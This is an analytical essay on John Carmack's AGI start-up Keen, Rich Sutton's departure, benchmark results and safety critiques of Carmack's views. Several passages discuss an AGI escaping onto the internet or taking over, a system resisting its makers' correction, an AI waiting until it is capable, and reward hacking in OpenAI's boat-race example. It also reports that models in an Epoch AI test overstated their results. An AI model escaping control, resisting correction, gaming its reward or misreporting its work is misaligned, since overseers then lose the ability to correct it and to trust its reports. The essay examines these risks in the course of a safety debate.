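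The two companies' technical choices suggest that they differ over the use of stored data. Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Keen's robot does three-quarters of its learning from stored play, and Carmack had wondered in Edmonton whether "a giant replay buffer" might be enough to stop a network forgetting. He had also asked whether neural networks trained in the standard way were "even the right thing", so he shared some of Sutton's doubts, but Sutton evidently wanted to act on them sooner or more thoroughly.

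Oak Lab starts from what its founders call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that nobody can teach a system everything beforehand, so the system must keep correcting itself. Their distant goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of Keen's original investors, Sutton said LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting, the overwriting of old skills by new ones, "totally curable". The people most confident of solving this problem no longer work for Carmack, but if Sutton is right, one of the main problems on Carmack's list is close to being solved.

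The departure is a serious loss for Keen. Javed was first author on its main paper, which had appeared the month before, and Sutton was the strongest reason for an outsider to take the company seriously. The departure left Keen with at most four of the six researchers Carmack had named in 2025, not counting any later hires. Sutton had shared Keen's target of a prototype by 2030.

The move is easier to welcome for the field as a whole. Carmack wanted more people searching from different starting points, and there are now two small companies instead of one. But their starting points are similar, since both assume that intelligence has to come from a stream of experience. If it doesn't, both are wrong. Sutton's departure isn't evidence against that premise, which he made a point of reaffirming, but it does suggest that he thought Keen's version of it too conventional.

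### The bet against the AI of 2026

Meanwhile, the large laboratories have made great progress on something close to Carmack's subject. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from Chollet's organisation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar interactive games that players must work out without instructions. When it came out, the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

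The best evidence so far against Carmack's bet is that a descendant of the language models he passed over mastered a whole set of new games. He had complained that networks play like idiots when they meet a new game. The result disproves any claim from 2025 that such models could never cope with unfamiliar games.

Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, so some of the skill came from what people had built around the model. But 70.3% is still a large gain from less than 1% eight months earlier, and adjusting the setup further is hardly one of Carmack's fundamental insights.

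More important to his case, the test doesn't measure lifelong learning or acting in real time, the two things Keen works on. Its games are turn-based, so a model can take any amount of time before each move, and a high score doesn't require the model to be any better at the games a month later. The score also doesn't show how OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI may have needed several new ideas, in which case Carmack was right that ideas were missing and only misjudged who would find them.

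Some leading researchers agree that the field still needs new ideas. Sutskever, who gave Carmack his reading list, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, and that making models a hundred times bigger would help but not transform what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then he had left OpenAI to run his own research start-up, so this view was also part of his business plan.

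In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can supply such ideas themselves. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

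That means human researchers could still contribute something in 2026 that the laboratories couldn't get by buying more computing time. It doesn't mean that AGI depends on an idea nobody has had, or that Keen would be the one to find it. The advantage may also be brief. Once models can invent methods as well as people do, a large laboratory could run thousands of copies at once to search for new ones, so Carmack would need to have found his insights before then.

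## Safety objections and Carmack's answers

Some of Carmack's critics were less worried that Keen would fail than that it might succeed. About a week after he announced his funding in August 2022, the online magazine Salon ran an opinion piece whose headline asked why society was entrusting human-level AI to technology executives. Carmack was the main example. The argument went roughly like this:

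1. AI already does serious harm. Social-media algorithms push hateful posts because such posts are popular and therefore profitable, and they had a part in the attack on the US Capitol, the war in Tigray and the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.
2. Human-level AI could do far more harm, and might even wipe out humanity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord rated it a bigger threat than nuclear war, pandemics or climate change in his book *The Precipice* (2020).
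3. Carmack is trying to build it without any concern for ethics or safety.
4. The public should therefore learn about the risk, agree on whether it is real, and get regulators to act. Nobody knows yet which rules would work, which is a reason to start developing them.

If AGI could kill everyone, it needs public oversight even when the person building it is careful, so the case for oversight doesn't depend on Carmack's attitude. He was also far from alone, since the piece counted 72 AGI projects around the world.

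The evidence for the danger is weaker than the piece made it look. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, but he offered this as his own judgement, and "existential catastrophe" also covers disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. The damage from social media shows that companies will deploy AI carelessly, but it is weak evidence that a machine could escape human control.

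### The evidence against Carmack

The charge against Carmack himself is based partly on his former employer. The piece described him as working "side by side" with Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, which it blamed for most of the harm. But Carmack worked on virtual-reality headsets, which have nothing to do with ranking posts. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he once offered to become Meta's "VR dictator", but that this didn't suit the company's culture.

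The piece also mentioned his "hacker ethics" alongside his children's games, as if the phrase meant recklessness. Carmack took the idea from Steven Levy's book *Hackers*, and to him it means sharing what you know and enjoying what other people make. That is why id Software released the full source code of its best-known games. The piece missed a real safety concern, which is that giving away a short program for AGI would be much riskier than giving away the code of Doom.

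When someone on Twitter asked about Keen's mission, Carmack replied, "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science!" "Mad Science" is plainly a joke, and "AGI or bust" fairly describes a company that planned to sell nothing before reaching AGI. The reply is not evidence of what precautions Keen takes.

In the most damaging quotation, Carmack said of AI ethics, "I really stay away from any of those discussions." The quotation is accurate, but he and Fridman had been talking about people who are mean to robots and whether an AI should be free to leave someone who treats it badly. Carmack had just warned that people may become too attached to simple AI systems. So "ethics" here mostly meant how people relate to machines. His next sentence would have been stronger evidence for his critics, because he put safety in the same category and called it "just premature".

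The piece also quoted him as saying that most people with a vision are "slightly less effective", and presented this as disdain for anything that restrains technology or profit. He made a similar point about how to get work done when Fridman asked him about the meaning of life. He said that people who don't focus on what is right in front of them tend to be less effective, though vision matters to some.

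In the same interview, Carmack explained why rival makers of VR software managed with a tenth of Meta's staff. He said a big company has to worry about privacy, safety and what parents think, while a small start-up can "just kind of cowboy off and do something interesting". He was talking about headsets, and he accepted that large companies have to deal with such concerns. Still, he knew that small companies escape some of the checks on large ones, and he seemed to consider this an advantage.

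### Why he expects no sudden jump

Carmack thinks safety can wait because he doesn't believe in a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. His reasons are mostly about hardware. He expects the first AGI to need thousands of GPUs, and data centres take years to build. He had heard of one whose builders wired the network wrongly and needed a month to redo it.

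Carmack called it "clearly nonsense" that an AGI could escape onto the internet and instantly take over other computers. A machine can open only so many connections a second, however clever it is. The AGI would also depend on particular chips and the links between them, so it couldn't simply move elsewhere. If it spread itself over a million phones, he said, it might run at a thousandth of the speed, so a day's thinking would take nearly three years.

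These are good arguments against a takeover in an afternoon, but they are much weaker against one that takes months, and the one about data centres is dated. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built a 100,000-GPU cluster in Memphis in 122 days. If an AGI installation needs 5,000 GPUs, that site could hold 20. Carmack guessed that each installation might run "a clan of 128" minds together, because fetching the network's parameters from memory is slow and one fetch can serve them all. The site could then run 2,560 minds without further construction. More hardware will be available the longer the missing ideas take to arrive.

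A LessWrong commenter who examined Carmack's position in 2022 pointed out that an AGI wouldn't have to copy itself, because it might write or train other systems that run on quite different hardware. The commenter conceded that if progress is smooth, the first AGI shouldn't be capable of this, though it might wait until it was. AI models can already do a crude version of this work. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, they ran their own training experiments but invented little.

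The commenter also thought Carmack's two main expectations conflict. Carmack expects a handful of key insights to produce AGI, and he expects gradual progress. The commenter argued that if five insights produce an interesting toy and the sixth produces a mind, the last step is sudden.

Carmack's partial answer is that someone would still have to educate the system, even once developers had all the ideas needed to build it. He wants it to learn partly by interacting with people in real time, which could take years, as raising a child does. But developers can copy a trained network, so they would need to go through this slow education only once.

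### When to start worrying

Carmack told Fridman that there will be time for these debates once people "know the shape of what we're debating". The Salon piece argued that work on rules should begin because nobody knows what to do, but Carmack sees the same ignorance as a reason to wait. Who is right depends on how much time there will be between the first clear evidence and the danger.

Carmack never gave a figure for how long a takeoff would take. A LessWrong commenter noted that he obviously finds a two-week takeoff implausible, but that nobody can tell what he thinks of a two-year one. Two years is very little time for a government to respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later.

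Carmack admitted that society is slow to agree on anything, and he said "maybe that's true" of the argument that safety work should therefore start early. He still wouldn't put any money into it, "because I don't think it's a problem yet". This fits badly with his reasons for founding Keen. A 2% chance of success was enough for him to spend a decade on AGI, so even a small chance of a fast takeoff should be worth some money.

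Carmack would wait to discuss safety and ethics until someone has a system at the level of a toddler. Waiting has advantages. Such a system would be fairly safe to experiment on, its developers could return it to an earlier state if it learned something bad, and researchers could study actual misbehaviour instead of guessing. Safety work done earlier may also be wasted if it assumes the wrong kind of system. The LessWrong commenter who told safety researchers to throw out most of their work if Carmack succeeded more or less conceded this point.

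But a toddler-level system is a poor signal for starting the safety debate. People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so they are unlikely to agree on when to start. The debate would also begin just as development sped up, because Carmack wants to bring in an "army of engineers" at that point to teach the system rather than to make it safe. He thinks AGI is "a done deal" from there.

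His habits as a programmer conflict with his view that safety work can wait until there is a system to study. He told Fridman that he once ran every code-checking tool he could find over id Software's couple of million lines of code, which had a reputation for being unusually robust, and was shocked by the number of errors. He concluded that good intentions don't prevent mistakes and that programmers need automated guardrails. He prefers tools that stop a program from running until someone fixes it to tests that may catch the fault later. Those tools need finished code to check, which supports waiting. But they check the code before it runs, and safety advocates would like him to apply the same preference to AGI.

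### Is alignment ordinary engineering?

The LessWrong commenter thought Carmack was too confident that safety would be manageable once the system existed. The commenter argued that everything engineers have made safe so far is narrow, so nobody has had to solve the "point this at exactly the thing we mean" problem, which researchers call alignment.

Carmack touched on this when Fridman asked whether an AGI needs a fear of death. He doubted it and added that "we will be in control of the reward signals", but that control may not be enough. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle for ever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players. The researchers had complete control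 of the reward, but they rewarded points when they wanted the boat to win.

In a game, this kind of failure is funny, and someone changes the reward and tries again. Carmack takes much the same view of self-driving cars, expecting people to accept imperfect ones because they could save 10,000 lives a year. That is sensible for cars, since each crash is a separate event that engineers can learn from, but it doesn't apply to a system that might be able to prevent its makers from correcting it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AGI would be such a system, and experiments with a robot that plays Pong can't resolve that disagreement.

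### Would he change his mind?

The same commenter was "pretty encouraged" by Carmack's manner, because he seemed to be thinking reasonably, wasn't casually dismissing other views, and would probably change direction if his picture of the situation changed. This assessment is slightly generous, because Carmack also told Fridman that "a certain class of people" enjoy thinking about impractical things.

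He does change his mind about technical matters, though. In the same interview he called working in real time with physical objects "an enormous handicap" and said he would almost write off anyone who made it central to their plans. Three years later Keen was demonstrating a robot with a joystick. His own experiments are probably more likely to persuade him than an essay.

Safety-minded people had considered recruiting Carmack. In the 2019 thread *John Carmack working on AGI*, someone suggested sending him a series of posts on alignment "in case he wants some interesting subproblems to think about". In 2022 two commenters agreed that he would be better suited to experimental safety work than to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's abstract theory. One of them cited his contempt for "architecture astronauts", programmers who design grand general systems and neglect the practical details.

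One of the two had also warned that trying to interest Carmack in AI safety might only lead him to start an AGI company a few years later. Another participant was amused to learn that something similar had happened, since Altman's approach had drawn Carmack into the field. But Altman wanted him for a company that was building AI, so this is poor evidence of how Carmack would have responded to an offer of safety work.

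Carmack has also tried to discuss the matter with Musk, whose fear of AGI he considers completely sincere. Musk didn't want to talk about it, and Carmack sensed some fatalism.

### A partner who welcomed succession

Sutton's arrival as Carmack's partner in September 2023 gave safety advocates a stronger reason to worry about Keen than anything Carmack had said. Carmack thought it was too early to discuss the dangers of AI. But two months before joining Keen, Sutton had said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

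Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told Jacobin that people with such views were "playing dice with humanity's future." He said he would make it a crime to deliberately try to create AI with interests of its own and the power to defeat people. Keen's robot is far from being such an AI. The company's long-term aim is closer, since Carmack wants a being that is curious and sets its own goals, but he pictures the result as hired help. He imagines companies ordering five AI workers from a website, and eventually an "entourage" of AIs that do whatever he wants.

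Sutton left Keen in July 2026, so his views are no longer a reason to worry about the company in particular. Carmack does not seem to have publicly revised his view of when safety work should start. In an April 2025 statement that Willison reproduces, he discussed a more immediate effect of AI. He called it an open question whether there would be more or fewer jobs for game developers, and said that refusing "power tools" to protect jobs was not a winning strategy.

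### Rules that begin with size

Lawmakers have since passed rules of the kind the Salon piece called for, but the main ones would not apply to Keen, the company that prompted the piece, which has been doing research and has had nothing to sell. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it largely exempts research on models not yet on the market. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

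It is possible to work out roughly what the European threshold costs. An Nvidia H100, a common GPU for training, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and $2 an hour is a plausible rent:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 7 million GPU-hours ≈ $14 million

Keen raised $20 million. It would have had to spend most of that on a single training run to reach the European threshold, and seven times the full amount to reach California's.

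There are good reasons to leave such a company alone. The most capable models so far have needed enormous training runs, so the size of a training run has been a reasonable guide to danger. Six researchers working with a robot that plays Pong pose no risk that a published safety plan would reduce. The paperwork would burden small laboratories most and could leave fewer of them, which should concern anyone who thinks the field is already too narrow.

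These thresholds are based on the assumption that powerful AI needs a lot of computation, which Carmack disputes. He thinks the right algorithm could learn from far less data than today's models use, and that its code would fit on a thumb drive. A small company would also probably be worse than Google at guarding that drive. The European law partly allows for powerful models below its threshold, because the Commission can designate them as systemic risks based on their abilities. If Carmack does "throw some scale at it", 5,000 GPUs would pass 10²⁵ calculations in about two months. But if his toddler-level AI needs only a tenth of that computation, he could build it without crossing either threshold.
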